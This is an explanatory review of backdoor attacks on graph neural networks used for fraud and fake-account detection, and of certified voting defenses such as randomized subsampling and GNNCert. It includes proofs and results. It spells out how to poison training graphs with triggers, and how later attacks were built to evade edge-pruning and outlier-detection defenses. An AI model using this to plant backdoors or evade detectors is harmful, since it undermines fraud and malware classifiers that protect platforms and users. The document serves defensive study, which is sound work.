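# Certified and training-time defenses of graph neural networks against backdoors

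## Graph classifiers, backdoors and what a certificate promises

A graph neural network (GNN) processes a graph, which is a set of nodes joined by edges, by passing information between connected nodes. Researchers use GNNs for tasks such as detecting fraud and malware, where somebody usually has a motive to fool the model. One way to fool it is a backdoor. The attacker tampers with training so that the model behaves normally until its input contains a small pattern, called the trigger, and then predicts the label the attacker chose. Certified defenses provide a proof that no trigger up to a stated size can change a prediction. Training-time defenses try to produce a usable model from data that may already be poisoned. For both, the practical questions are how large a trigger the defense covers and how much it reduces accuracy on inputs without a trigger.

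### From a network of contacts to a label

Suppose a platform wants to know whether Ada's account is fake. It draws a graph whose nodes are Ada and her four contacts, Ben, Cleo, Dan and Eve. Edges connect Ada to each contact and Ben to Cleo. A classifier takes in this graph and returns "fake" or "genuine". In *Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2021) built such graphs for 1,481 labelled Twitter users from their followers and the accounts they followed. The graphs averaged 63 nodes.

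A GNN labels a graph by message passing, in which every node repeatedly updates its own description using its neighbours' descriptions. In a graph of five accounts, suppose each account starts with one number, its count of connections. Ada has 4, Ben and Cleo have 2 each, and Dan and Eve have 1 each. In one round of message passing, every node takes the average of its own number and its neighbours' numbers. Ada moves to 2, Ben and Cleo to 2.67, and Dan and Eve to 2.5. Averaging all five gives 2.47, a single number for the whole graph that a last layer could use to choose a label. If Dan and Eve are also connected, one round gives Ada 2.4 and everyone else 2.67, and the number for the graph rises to 2.61. The new edge has not yet changed Ben's and Cleo's numbers, but it will in the next round, when Ada's changed number enters their averages.

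Real GNNs replace the single number with a vector and the plain average with a function that has trained weights. In *Graph Backdoor*, Xi, Pang and colleagues (2020) write round k as Z(k) = Aggregate(A, Z(k−1); θ(k)), where Z(k) holds the node vectors, A records which nodes share an edge, and θ(k) holds the weights. A "readout" function then pools the vectors from the last round into one vector for the graph. After K rounds, a node can influence only nodes within K steps. Within that range, a few edges can change many node vectors at once, which helps both classification and an attacker.

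Labelling Ada's whole network is graph classification. In node classification, the platform would keep all its accounts in one large graph and label each node. Attackers typically target a graph classifier by rewiring connections among existing nodes, whereas those targeting a node classifier usually attach new nodes to a victim and choose those nodes' features. *Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of linking a set of fake accounts to a user.

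### Planting the backdoor

Zhang and colleagues' attack on graph classification shows the backdoor procedure in its simplest form. The attacker needs no knowledge of the GNN, only the ability to alter some training graphs and, later, a test graph. Such access is plausible where a platform crowdsources its training data.

1. The attacker chooses a trigger, here a random subgraph with a fixed number of nodes (the trigger size) and a fixed density, the share of its node pairs that have an edge.
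2. The attacker plants it in a small fraction of the training graphs, by picking that many nodes at random in each graph and replacing the connections among them with the trigger's.
3. The attacker flips the labels of those graphs to the target label. For a fraudster that is "genuine".
4. The defender, suspecting nothing, trains on the data. The poisoned graphs have little in common except the trigger and the label, so the model comes to associate the two.
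5. The attacker plants the trigger in a test graph, such as the network of a real fake account, and the model very likely returns "genuine".

On the Twitter data the default trigger had 13 nodes, a fifth of the average network, and the attacker poisoned 5% of the training graphs, or about 49 of 987. Two measures describe the outcome. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs, not truly of the target label, that the model gives the target label; it was 0.82. Clean accuracy is accuracy on test inputs without a trigger. It was 0.71 for a model trained on clean data and 0.69 for one trained on the poisoned data, a drop that few operators would notice. (Zhang and colleagues call the second figure "backdoor accuracy"; many later papers call both clean accuracy, so it is worth checking each time which training data lies behind the number.)

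An attack success rate should be compared with how often a clean model makes the same error. A model trained and tested without the trigger labelled 19% of the fake Twitter users genuine. The figure was 28% with the trigger only in the training graphs, 24% with it only in the test graphs, and 82% with it in both. The trigger's exact pattern made little difference. When the attackers drew a new random subgraph of the same size and density for each graph, the success rate was still 81%. A defense that searches for one repeated subgraph would therefore miss this version of the attack.

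Later tests of defenses draw on a small stock of attacks, which differ mainly in how they make the trigger:

- SBA, the usual name for the attack just described, uses random subgraphs.
- GTA, from Xi and colleagues, trains a generator that fits a trigger's edges and features to each individual graph.
- UGBA, from Dai and colleagues, generates triggers whose features resemble those of the nodes they attach to, and picks the nodes to poison with care so that fewer are needed.
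- DPGBA, which Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Graph Backdoor Attacks*, introduced, trains the generator against an outlier detector, so that the triggers fit the distribution of the clean data.
- TRAP, from Yang, De Vel and colleagues (2022), in *Transferable Graph Backdoor Attack*, adds and deletes edges wherever a stand-in model's gradients show the most effect, so its triggers have no fixed pattern at all.

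In the original GTA attack, the attacker gives the victim a backdoored pre-trained model. Dai and colleagues, and others after them, instead use GTA's generator to poison training data.

### Why anyone wants a proof

UGBA and DPGBA were each designed to evade a defense that had worked against earlier attacks. Dai and colleagues noticed that earlier triggers joined nodes with little in common. On a large citation graph, they deleted the 10% of edges whose endpoints were least similar. GTA's success rate fell from 94.8% to 1.4%, and the model trained on poisoned data lost about one point of clean accuracy. They then designed UGBA to evade this defense. Zhang, Lin and colleagues later found that UGBA's triggers, though similar in direction to their targets, had unusually large feature values. On PubMed, another citation graph, an off-the-shelf outlier detector that discarded the most anomalous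 3% of the data cut UGBA's success rate from 92.3% to zero, and GTA's also fell to zero. The team therefore built DPGBA to evade outlier detectors.

These defenses are empirical, so they are known to work only against the attacks they were tested on. They look for a property that poisoned data happens to have, and Kato, Meguro and colleagues point out in *Flexible Noise Based Robustness Certification Against Backdoor Attacks in Graph Neural Networks* that an attacker who knows the property can craft poisoned data without it. Some defenses fail even before the attacker adapts. When Zhang, Jia and colleagues tested a detector that searches for unusually dense subgraphs against SBA, it found the trigger in only 5% of the triggered Twitter graphs, even though they had given it the true trigger size.

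A certificate is a proof that a prediction stays the same under every change up to a stated size. It covers all attacks within that size, including TRAP's patternless edits and attacks that nobody has invented yet. Each proof applies to one prediction on one input, so a defense may certify Ada's network against ten changed node pairs and Ben's against none. A node pair is any two nodes of the graph, connected or not, and changing it means adding or deleting the edge between them. Some certificates are certain, while others rely on random sampling and hold with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%.

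Papers summarise results on a test set with certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and certifies at a given attack size. If a model labels 70 of 100 test graphs correctly, and 40 of those 70 have certificates that cover at least three changed node pairs, certified accuracy at three is 0.40. *GNNCert* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes the measure as a lower bound on accuracy under any attack of that size. Accuracy under a particular attack may be much higher. The proof gives no guarantee beyond the certified size, so a certificate that covers only triggers smaller than any attacker would use has little practical value.

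### Three different promises

The word "certified" covers guarantees that differ in what the attacker may alter. A(D, G) denotes the label that a model trained on dataset D assigns to graph G, and D′ and G′ denote altered versions of D and G.

| Certificate | What the attacker may change | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Test-time | the test graph | f(G′) = f(G), for one given model f |
| Training-time | the training data | A(D′, G) = A(D, G) |
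| Joint | both | A(D′, G′) = A(D, G) |

A test-time certificate guarantees that a model, backdoored or not, gives the same label with and without the trigger, but not that the label is correct. Suppose Ada's account is fake and a poisoned model labels her network genuine before anyone adds a trigger, as happened to 28% of the fake Twitter users above. A certificate for three node pairs then guarantees that her network will keep that label after changes to any three pairs. A model that labels every network genuine has a perfect test-time certificate at every size and catches no fake accounts. Certified accuracy guards against this by counting only correct labels, but a defender in the field does not know which labels are correct or whether the graph at hand already carries a trigger. If it carries one larger than the certified size, the certificate may guarantee that the model keeps giving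 the attacker's label.

A training-time certificate has the opposite gap, because it does not cover changes to the test graph. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) gives one for graphs, guaranteeing that a bounded change to the training data cannot alter the label of a given test graph. Suppose the training data is clean, and the model has correctly learned that genuine users' contacts tend to know one another. The model labels Ada's network "fake". The attacker adds a few edges among her contacts, and the model now labels it "genuine". The certificate for her original network is still valid, since it does not apply to the rewired one. A new certificate for the rewired network would not help either, because it would show that clean training data also yields "genuine", which is true.

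In *Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) removed every DPGBA trigger from the training data, trained a two-layer GNN on what was left, and attached triggers at test time. On Cora, a small citation graph, 34.7% of the triggered nodes received the target label, against 14.3% for random guessing. On the larger OGB-arxiv graph, the figures were 5.4% and 2.5%. Guessing is a rough baseline because it ignores the mistakes the model would make without triggers, and the second gap is small in absolute terms. Still, the Cora result is hard to explain unless the triggers imitate neighbours that nodes of the target class really have, a resemblance that cleaning the training data can't remove.

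The joint certificate compares the worst case, poisoned data and a triggered graph, with the case in which the attacker did nothing. *BagFlip*, by Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, defines it for any classifier. The attacker may modify up to r training examples and also the test input, within a stated limit for each, and the prediction must hold for every combination. Checking each combination is infeasible because with 1,000 training examples and r = 10 there can be more than 10^30 altered datasets. A defender would apply the guarantee to training data that may already be poisoned. If at most r examples are poisoned, the prediction is the same one that clean data would have given. It can still be wrong, but the error would then come from the model rather than the attack.

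A test-time certificate and a training-time certificate do not add up to a joint one, at least for a defender who has the poisoned model and the triggered graph. The test-time certificate guarantees that the poisoned model's prediction for the triggered graph matches its label for the clean graph, and the training-time certificate guarantees that this prediction matches the clean model's label for the triggered graph. Neither guarantees that it matches the clean model's label for the clean graph, which is the one that matters.

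Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, combine all of this in one definition with four budgets: how many training examples the attacker may alter, how much the features of each may change, how much the labels may change, and how much the test input may change. The certificate covers only test-time attacks if the first budget is zero, and only training-time attacks if the last is zero. They argue for reporting the whole region of budgets that a prediction survives, because a single radius does not show how the tolerance for one kind of change depends on the others. The definition as it stands lets the attacker replace training examples but not add or delete them, so it does not cover a malicious user who submits extra graphs to a crowdsourced dataset.

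### Ten votes

Most of these certificates rely on a majority vote. The defender either runs an ordinary GNN, called the base classifier, on many altered or partial versions of the graph, or trains many base classifiers on different parts of the data. The voting classifier returns the label with the most votes.

Suppose ten voters classify Ada's network, and eight vote "fake" and two "genuine". An attacker who corrupts one voter can turn a "fake" vote into a "genuine" one, which makes the count seven to three and cuts the lead by two. With two corrupted voters, the count is six to four and the label stands. With three, it is five all, and the outcome depends on the rule for ties. In general, if the leading label has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the label survives k corrupted voters whenever n₁ − k > n₂ + k. This condition does not depend on how the attacker corrupts the voters or on the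 internals of the base classifier, so it holds against every attack that corrupts at most k voters.

A voting defense has to limit how many voters a small change can reach. If all ten voters saw the whole graph, a single trigger could sway all of them, and the vote would give no protection. Zhang, Jia and colleagues, who built a certified defense against their own backdoor attack, show each voter a random sample of the test graph's node pairs, so that most voters miss a small trigger. Xia and colleagues observe that voting defenses differ mainly in how they create their voters.

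The number of voters needed grows quickly with the size of the trigger. A trigger of T nodes can change up to T(T−1)/2 node pairs, which is one pair for two nodes, three for three and six for four. Suppose each changed pair can corrupt one voter. The eight-to-two vote on Ada's network is then certain to withstand a two-node trigger, but a three-node trigger can bring it to a tie. Ten unanimous voters withstand four changes, too few for a four-node trigger. The 13-node trigger from the Twitter experiment can change 78 pairs, and to withstand that the defender would need at least 157 voters in complete agreement. A Twitter network of average size and density has roughly a thousand edges. If these were divided among 157 voters, each would have only six or seven edges from which to tell a fake account from a genuine one.

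## Voting over random subsamples of the test graph

The certified defense of Zhang and colleagues gives a test-time certificate. To classify a graph, the defender does the following:

1. List all the graph's node pairs and draw a random fraction β of them, by default 10%.
2. Keep the edges between the drawn pairs and delete all others. The nodes stay.
3. Recalculate any node features that depend on the edges, such as a node's number of connections.
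4. Let the base classifier label the thinned graph, which is called a subsample.
5. Repeat this d times, by default 100, and return the label with the most votes.

Step 3 matters because on the Twitter graphs a node's only feature is its number of connections. If the subsamples kept the original counts, all of them would carry traces of the trigger, even those that contain none of its edges.

The method comes from image classification. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, kept a random set of pixels, blanked the rest and took a vote over the classifier's predictions on many such images. They called this randomized ablation, and Zhang and colleagues call their graph version randomized subsampling. Levine and Feizi gave blanked pixels their own code, distinct from black and white, so that the classifier could identify which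 pixels were missing. In the graph version, a blanked pair of nodes becomes a pair without an edge, so the base classifier cannot distinguish a deleted edge from one that never existed. The proof holds with either encoding, but the graph classifier has less information.

### Why a small trigger cannot swing the vote

Ada's network of five accounts has ten node pairs. If each subsample keeps two pairs, there are 45 possible subsamples. Suppose the base classifier labels 40 of these subsamples "fake".

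The attacker now connects Dan and Eve, which changes one pair. Nine of the 45 subsamples include that pair. The other 36 are unchanged, so their votes stay the same. Even if all nine affected votes switch from "fake" to "genuine", 31 votes for "fake" remain. Two changed pairs affect 17 subsamples and leave at least 23 votes for "fake", just over half. Three changed pairs affect 24 subsamples and could leave only 16. The label "fake" is therefore guaranteed to survive any two changes, but the guarantee does not extend to three.

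For the general case, let s be the number of node pairs in the graph, z the number that each subsample keeps, and R the number that the attacker changes. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a. The chance that a subsample misses all R changed pairs is

C(s−R, z) / C(s, z).

Those subsamples vote as before. If the leading label has a share p of all votes, the attacker can reduce that share by at most the chance that a subsample includes a changed pair. The label keeps its majority if

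p − [1 − C(s−R, z) / C(s, z)] > 0.5,

which rearranges to the condition that Zhang and colleagues use:

C(s−R, z) > (1.5 − p) C(s, z).

The certified number of changes is the largest R that satisfies the condition. With three or more labels, the leading label may not need half the votes to win, so Levine and Feizi also give a version that compares its share with the runner-up's. That version requires bounds that hold for every label's share at once. The two versions give the same result when the vote is unanimous.

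To convert R from pairs to nodes, the certified trigger size is set to the largest T for which T(T−1)/2, the number of pairs among T nodes, is at most R. This assumes the worst case, in which the trigger changes every pair of its nodes by adding or removing an edge. A real trigger often places an edge where one already exists, which leaves that pair unchanged. The default Twitter trigger connects 80% of its pairs and the average Twitter graph connects 52%, so the trigger should change only about half of its 78 pairs.

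The proof assumes a fixed set of nodes and covers only changes to edges. It does not apply to an attacker who attaches new accounts or edits profile features.

### Estimating the share of votes

An average Twitter graph has 63 nodes and therefore 1,953 node pairs, and a 10% subsample keeps 196 of those pairs. There are too many possible subsamples to run the base classifier on all of them, so the defender draws 100 at random and uses the results to compute a lower bound on p with the standard Clopper-Pearson method.

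Suppose the classifier labels all 100 subsamples "fake". The true share of "fake" labels among all possible subsamples could still be below 100%, since the draw may have missed a few that would be labeled differently. But if the true share were 93.3%, the chance of 100 "fake" votes in a row would be 0.933^100, or about one in a thousand. The defender can therefore say with 99.9% confidence that the share is at least 0.933, and uses this figure as p in the condition. For a unanimous vote of d subsamples, the bound is 0.001^(1/d). For a vote of 90 to 10, the bound is 0.775, well below the observed 0.90.

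At that confidence level, each certificate has at most a one in a thousand chance of using a bound that is too high. Across Twitter's 494 test graphs, the expected number of such errors is about 0.5. Levine and Feizi choose the leading label with one set of draws and bound its share with a second, but Zhang and colleagues use a single set for both, which can make the chance of error somewhat higher than stated.

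### A ceiling of three or four nodes

The figures in this table are calculated from Zhang and colleagues' formula at their default settings, for a graph of 63 nodes. They are not experimental results.

| Votes for the leading label | Lower bound on its share | Certified pairs, R | Certified trigger size, T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76 of 100 | 0.61 | 1 | 2 nodes |
| 90 of 100 | 0.78 | 3 | 3 nodes |
| 100 of 100 | 0.93 | 5 | 3 nodes |
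| Unanimous, unlimited votes | 1.00 | 6 | 4 nodes |

The defender can't certify anything with 75 or fewer votes out of 100. If all 100 votes agree, certification requires the chance that a subsample misses every changed pair to exceed 1.5 − 0.933, or 0.567. That chance is 0.589 for five changed pairs but only 0.530 for six. A four-node trigger can change six pairs, so even a unanimous vote certifies only against triggers of up to three nodes.

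More votes help only a little. As the number of votes grows, a unanimous vote pushes p towards 1 and the required chance falls towards 0.5. Six changed pairs pass once there are about 230 unanimous votes, but seven never do, because their chance is 0.476, which is below 0.5. The largest trigger that can be certified at β = 10% therefore has four nodes.

This ceiling hardly depends on the size of the graph, because a subsample misses any one changed pair with a probability of about 1 − β and misses all R of them with a probability of about (1 − β)^R. For a graph of 782 nodes, the limits are again five pairs with 100 votes and six with unlimited votes. For a 12-node graph they are four and five, slightly lower because 10% of its 66 pairs rounds up to seven. A three-node trigger covers a quarter of the 12-node graph but less than half a percent of the 782-node one, so a trigger that grows in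 proportion to the graph soon exceeds the certified limit.

The defender can raise the limit on R by keeping fewer pairs in each subsample. For small β and unlimited unanimous votes, the limit is roughly 0.69/β, so halving β to 5% about doubles it, to 13 pairs. That is only enough to cover a five-node trigger, and halving β also shrinks each subsample of a Twitter graph from about 100 edges to about 50. Covering the 13-node trigger from the attack experiments would require keeping less than 1% of the pairs.

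Jia, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that the certified number of changes is tight for the top label, so a better proof would not increase it. If the attacker makes one more change, there is some base classifier with the same bounds on its vote shares for which the voting classifier changes its answer or ends in a tie. An example is a base classifier that switches to the attacker's label whenever a subsample contains a changed pair. Real classifiers are unlikely to be so fragile, but a proof that treats the base classifier as a black box cannot rule it out. A defender who wants larger certificates has to learn something about the classifier or create the voters differently, as Xia and colleagues later did by replacing random draws with a fixed division of the graph.

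### Training the base classifier on thinned graphs

For a certified label to also be correct, the base classifier must identify a fake account from a tenth of the usual information. Training a GNN only on full graphs gives it no examples this sparse.

Zhang and colleagues therefore change the training as well. Each time the training algorithm takes a batch of graphs, it thins every graph at the same ratio β before updating the weights. The effect on the voting classifier for Twitter, with the default 13-node trigger, was large:

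| Training of the base classifier | Clean accuracy, trained on clean data | Clean accuracy, trained on poisoned data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| On complete graphs | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.97 |
| On subsamples | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.35 |

Twitter has two classes of nearly equal size, so an accuracy of 0.48 is no better than random guessing. The attack's success rate also rose above the 0.82 it reached with no defense. Training on subsamples brought both accuracies back to the level of the undefended models.

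The 0.35 does not quite match the paper's main result. Zhang and colleagues report that the defense lowered attack success on Twitter by 0.39, which would take it from 0.82 to 0.43, and lowered the clean accuracy of the model trained on poisoned data by 0.02. Variation between training runs may explain part of the gap, since they also report two accuracies, 0.67 and 0.69, for the undefended backdoored model at the default settings. Whether the remaining "success" is 0.35 or 0.43, some of it is ordinary error, because the undefended backdoored model's success rate was already 28% on graphs without a trigger.

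### Results on three datasets

Besides Twitter, the experiments covered Bitcoin and COLLAB. The Bitcoin set has 658 graphs, each showing one transaction and those that exchanged money with it, and the task is to detect illicit transactions. COLLAB has 5,000 networks of scientific collaborators, which the classifier sorts into three fields of physics. The default trigger size was 20% of the average graph size, rounded up.

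| Dataset | Average nodes | Default trigger | Most pairs it can change | Attack success, no defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | 12 | 3 nodes | 3 | 0.78 |
| Twitter | 63 | 13 nodes | 78 | 0.82 |
| COLLAB | 73 | 15 nodes | 105 | 0.75 |

On all three datasets, voting reduced attack success and, to some extent, clean accuracy. Raising β increased both, since a larger subsample contains more of the graph and more of the trigger. Using more than about ten subsamples hardly affected the predictions, but certificates require more, because ten unanimous votes establish only that the vote share is at least 0.501 at 99.9% confidence, which is too low to certify a prediction against even one changed pair.

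Voting failed against larger triggers. On Twitter, a trigger at 30% of the average graph size has 19 nodes and can change 171 node pairs. Without the defense, the attack succeeded on about 90% of graphs, and voting lowered that rate by less than one percentage point. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to small certified trigger sizes. On Twitter, every certified size was below 10% of the average graph size, or at most six nodes, and their formula allows at most three for a graph of average size.

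Bitcoin is the only dataset whose default trigger is small enough for the certificate to cover. However, certifying a 12-node graph against a three-node trigger requires the leading label to win more than 90% of the votes, and each vote is based on a subsample with only about two edges.

### Why the attack can fail beyond the certified size

Small certificates do not explain the whole pattern. Triggers of 13 and 19 nodes are both far above the certified maximum, but the defense roughly halved the success of one and barely changed that of the other.

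The proof counts a vote as lost as soon as a subsample includes one changed pair. If the 13-node trigger changes about 38 pairs, only around 2% of subsamples miss them all, so by that standard the trigger should easily defeat the vote. But most of the other subsamples contain very little of the trigger. The 78 pairs among 13 randomly chosen accounts would normally hold about 41 edges, and the trigger raises this to about 62. A 10% subsample would then contain six of these edges instead of four, and a classifier can easily miss two extra edges out of a hundred. For the 19-node trigger, the same calculation gives 14 edges instead of nine, which may be enough to activate the backdoor. These averages are calculated from the published densities, so they make the explanation plausible but don't prove it.

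Training on subsamples may contribute too. It removes parts of the poisoned training graphs as well as the clean ones, so the model has less chance to learn the trigger. The experiments do not separate this effect from that of voting.

Levine and Feizi found a similar gap with images. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, their median certificate covered eight changed pixels. Their attack on the voting classifier had to change a median of 31 pixels to make it give a wrong answer or abstain. The true limit for a typical image lies between these two numbers, because a stronger attack might need fewer than 31. A stronger attack might also do better in the Twitter experiment. Zhang and colleagues tested a random subgraph not designed to survive thinning, and an attacker who knows about the vote could look for one that does.

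### Other datasets and other attacks

The accuracy lost to subsampling depends heavily on the data. On Levine and Feizi's digit images, keeping 45 of the 784 pixels gave a median certificate of eight pixels and an accuracy of 96.7%, against 99.1% for an ordinary network. Accuracy was 32% with five pixels and 98.8% with 100, but keeping 100 reduced the median certificate to four pixels. The loss was larger on the small colour photographs in CIFAR-10, where keeping 75 of the 1,024 pixels gave a median certificate of seven pixels and an accuracy of 78.3%, against 93.0% for an undefended network.

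Two teams tested the defense against later graph attacks of their own, and neither recommended it. Xi and colleagues, who developed GTA, adapted the method because their attack changes node features as well as edges. Their version deletes a random share of the nodes and sets the same share of the remaining nodes' features to zero. On a classifier of toxic molecules, removing more made the attack succeed less often but also lowered clean accuracy, and they concluded that the defense might not be viable. However, they applied it only to incoming graphs and do not describe training the classifier on subsampled ones. Zhang and colleagues' Twitter results show how much damage omitting that training can do, so the test is weak evidence about the full defense.

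Yang and colleagues, who developed TRAP, did train on subsamples. They kept 10% of the structure and used ten subsamples, too few to certify anything at the 99.9% level, so their test measures only how the vote performs in practice. The table shows their results for graph convolutional networks, a common type of GNN. WinMal contains graphs of the system calls in Windows programs, and FRANKENSTEIN contains graphs of molecules. In the table, clean accuracy is the accuracy of models trained on clean data.

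| Dataset | Average edges | Clean accuracy, no defense | Clean accuracy, with defense | Attack success, no defense | Attack success, with defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRANKENSTEIN | 18 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.96 | 0.28 |
| Fingerprint | 8 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| PROTEINS | 73 | 0.72 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| WinMal | 1,849 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.66 |

On FRANKENSTEIN and PROTEINS, the defended classifier is no better than always predicting the larger class, which would score about 0.55 and 0.60. The loss of edges does not by itself explain the drop in accuracy. A subsample of a FRANKENSTEIN graph has about two edges left, but a Fingerprint subsample has fewer than one on average, and accuracy there barely changed. Subsampling the structure does not alter the node features, which may be enough to classify a fingerprint.

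Subsampling works best against small triggers, because a subsample is more likely to miss them entirely. TRAP changed five node pairs per graph, and a 10% subsample misses all five more than half the time, whatever the graph's size. This counts against Yang and colleagues' suggestion that the attack survives because TRAP's changes are too small for subsampling to destroy completely.

Low accuracy is a likelier reason on PROTEINS, where the voting classifier trained on poisoned data mislabelled six in ten graphs that had no trigger. The backdoor may therefore have contributed little to the attack success rate of 0.61. Low accuracy cannot fully explain the result on WinMal, where the classifier's clean accuracy was 0.75. If the test set had the same mix of classes as the full dataset, the classifier could have mislabelled at most about 42% of the malware before the trigger was added, but the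 attack success rate was 66%. Ignoring sampling error from using only ten votes, changing five pairs can overturn a label only if it initially had less than about 91% of the votes. Many malware graphs must therefore have been labelled correctly with a smaller share than that.

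## Voting over a fixed division of the test graph

GNNCert, Xia and colleagues' defense, uses a fixed division of the test graph instead of random subsamples. It assigns each edge to exactly one of N subgraphs, 30 by default. The base classifier labels every subgraph, and GNNCert predicts the label with the most votes. Adding or deleting one edge alters one subgraph and therefore at most one vote. The certificate holds with certainty because the defender counts all N votes instead of estimating their shares from a sample.

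### One subgraph for each edge

A hash function decides where an edge goes. It turns a string of characters into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same string. For each edge, the defender does the following:

1. Write the identifiers of its two nodes one after the other, smaller first.
2. Apply the hash function, by default one called MD5, to get a large whole number.
3. Divide by N, take the remainder and add one. The result is the number of the subgraph.

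Every subgraph keeps all the nodes and their features, but only its own edges.

Suppose Ada, Ben, Cleo, Dan and Eve have the identifiers 1 to 5, and N is three. For simplicity, this example skips the hash function and reads the string as an ordinary number. The edge between Ada and Ben gives 12, which leaves no remainder when divided by three, so it goes to subgraph 1. Ada's edge to Eve also goes there. Her edge to Cleo goes to subgraph 2, and her edge to Dan and the edge between Ben and Cleo go to subgraph 3. If the attacker now connects Dan and Eve, the string is 45 and the new edge goes to subgraph 1. Subgraphs 2 and 3 and their votes do not change.

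As with random subsampling, the defender has to recalculate any features that depend on the edges, here within each subgraph.

The base classifier again has to learn from sparse graphs. Xia and colleagues divided the training graphs in the same way and trained on the pieces, which improved certified accuracy.

### From the vote margin to a certificate

As in the ten-vote example, k corrupted votes can reduce the winning label's lead over the runner-up from n₁ − n₂ to n₁ − n₂ − 2k. The label survives if the lead is still positive, or if it is zero and the label wins ties. GNNCert numbers the labels and gives ties to the lower number. Let t be 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 if it would not. The label then survives whenever n₁ − n₂ − 2k ≥ t, so the certified number of changed edges is

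R = ⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2⌋,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With more than two labels, the runner-up is the strongest rival, and the lowest-numbered one if several have equal votes.

Xia and colleagues' printed formula is equivalent to ⌊(n₁ − n₂ + 1 − t) / 2⌋, which is sometimes one too high. If two subgraphs both vote for label 2, it gives ⌊(2 − 0 + 1 − 1) / 2⌋ = 1, so the label should survive one changed edge. But one corrupted vote ties the count at one vote each, and the tie goes to label 1. The corrected formula gives ⌊(2 − 0 − 1) / 2⌋ = 0. The proof in their appendix ends with a strict inequality that also gives zero, so the only mistake is in the rounding. *Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks against Graph Perturbation Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of division to protect explanations of a GNN's predictions, and prints the correct bound.

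Tie-breaking matters at the default of 30 subgraphs. If the predicted label wins ties, a unanimous vote certifies it against 15 changed edges, which covers every pair among six nodes. If the label loses ties, the limit is 14, which covers only a five-node trigger. A platform mainly concerned about fake accounts passing as genuine could therefore let "fake" win ties. It could also use 31 subgraphs, since a unanimous vote would then certify 15 changes for either label.

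The next table gives the limits for the three values of N that Xia and colleagues tested, calculated from the corrected formula for a unanimous vote. Its last two columns show the average number of edges in a graph divided by N.

| Subgraphs, N | Certified pairs, label wins / loses ties | Certified trigger size, wins / loses ties | Edges per subgraph, Twitter | Edges per subgraph, PROTEINS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
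| 10 | 5 / 4 | 3 / 3 nodes | about 100 | 7.3 |
| 30 | 15 / 14 | 6 / 5 nodes | about 33 | 2.4 |
| 50 | 25 / 24 | 7 / 7 nodes | about 20 | 1.5 |

In experiments by Xia and colleagues, certified accuracy against larger changes generally rose with N. A larger N also tends to lower accuracy without an attack, because each vote is based on fewer edges. Compared with an ordinary GNN trained on the same clean data, the voting classifier's accuracy was at most 3% lower on six of the eight datasets, but up to 15% lower on REDDIT-B (online discussions) and NCI1 (chemical compounds). They suggest a smaller N where the loss is too large, though N = 1 provides no defense.

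The certificate assumes that every changed pair falls in a different subgraph, so the guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the hash function. Fifteen pairs scattered at random over 30 subgraphs would reach only about 12 of them, but an attacker who knows the function can look for six nodes whose 15 pairs all fall in different subgraphs. Xia and colleagues also prove that no larger certificate is possible without some knowledge of the base classifier.

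### Dividing the features as well

Dividing the edges gives no protection against edited node features, because every subgraph contains every node's features. Against an attacker who edits only features, GNNCert divides the features instead. It hashes each node's identifier to assign the node to one of N groups. Each subgraph keeps all the edges but only one group's features, and the defender sets the other features to a fixed value such as zero. Changing all of one node's features can then alter only one vote.

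GTA, the attack with generated triggers, changes both edges and features. To defend against such attacks, the defender combines the two divisions by pairing every group of edges with every group of features. With 30 groups of each, there are 900 subgraphs. Each edge appears in 30 of them, as do each node's features, so changing one edge or one node's features can change up to 30 votes. If the vote is unanimous and its label wins ties, the prediction withstands 450 changed votes, and so any 15 changes to edges or nodes' features. The limit is the same as for edges alone, but each vote is based on only a thirtieth of the edges and a thirtieth of the features.

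### Comparison with three randomized methods

Xia and colleagues compared edge division with Zhang and colleagues' random subsampling and with two methods that add random noise to the graph, by Wang and colleagues and by Bojchevski and colleagues. The noise methods randomly switch node pairs between connected and unconnected, here with a probability of 0.3, and take a vote over the noisy copies. Each randomized method used 1,000 votes per graph and a confidence of 99.9%. GNNCert had the highest certified accuracy in most cases across eight datasets.

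Their explanation is that a changed edge reaches only one of GNNCert's subgraphs but many of the random graphs. However, the certificate depends on the share of votes a changed edge reaches, and the settings gave GNNCert an advantage there. Each GNNCert subgraph holds about 3.3% of the edges, while each random subsample kept 10%. At 10%, random subsampling cannot certify more than six changed pairs, even with a unanimous vote. If the subsamples also kept 3.3%, the same formula would allow about 20, more than GNNCert's 15, because a random subsample that contains several changed pairs still counts as only one lost vote. The comparison therefore shows that GNNCert beats its rivals at their usual settings, but it does not show that a fixed division always certifies more.

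GNNCert's speed advantage is clearer. On MUTAG, a set of 188 molecules, it took 8 seconds to classify and certify the test graphs, while the randomized methods took 25 to 48 seconds. On NCI1, it took 22 seconds, while they took 525 to 4,488. When Xia and colleagues limited the randomized methods to 30 votes, they ran almost as fast as GNNCert on MUTAG, but their certified accuracy dropped quickly as the number of changed edges grew. With subsampling at 10%, 30 unanimous votes are enough to certify only three pairs.

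GNNCert's base classifier was also the most accurate on MUTAG, at 92%, compared with 68% to 89% for the others. The voting classifier's certified accuracy for one changed edge was 92% too.

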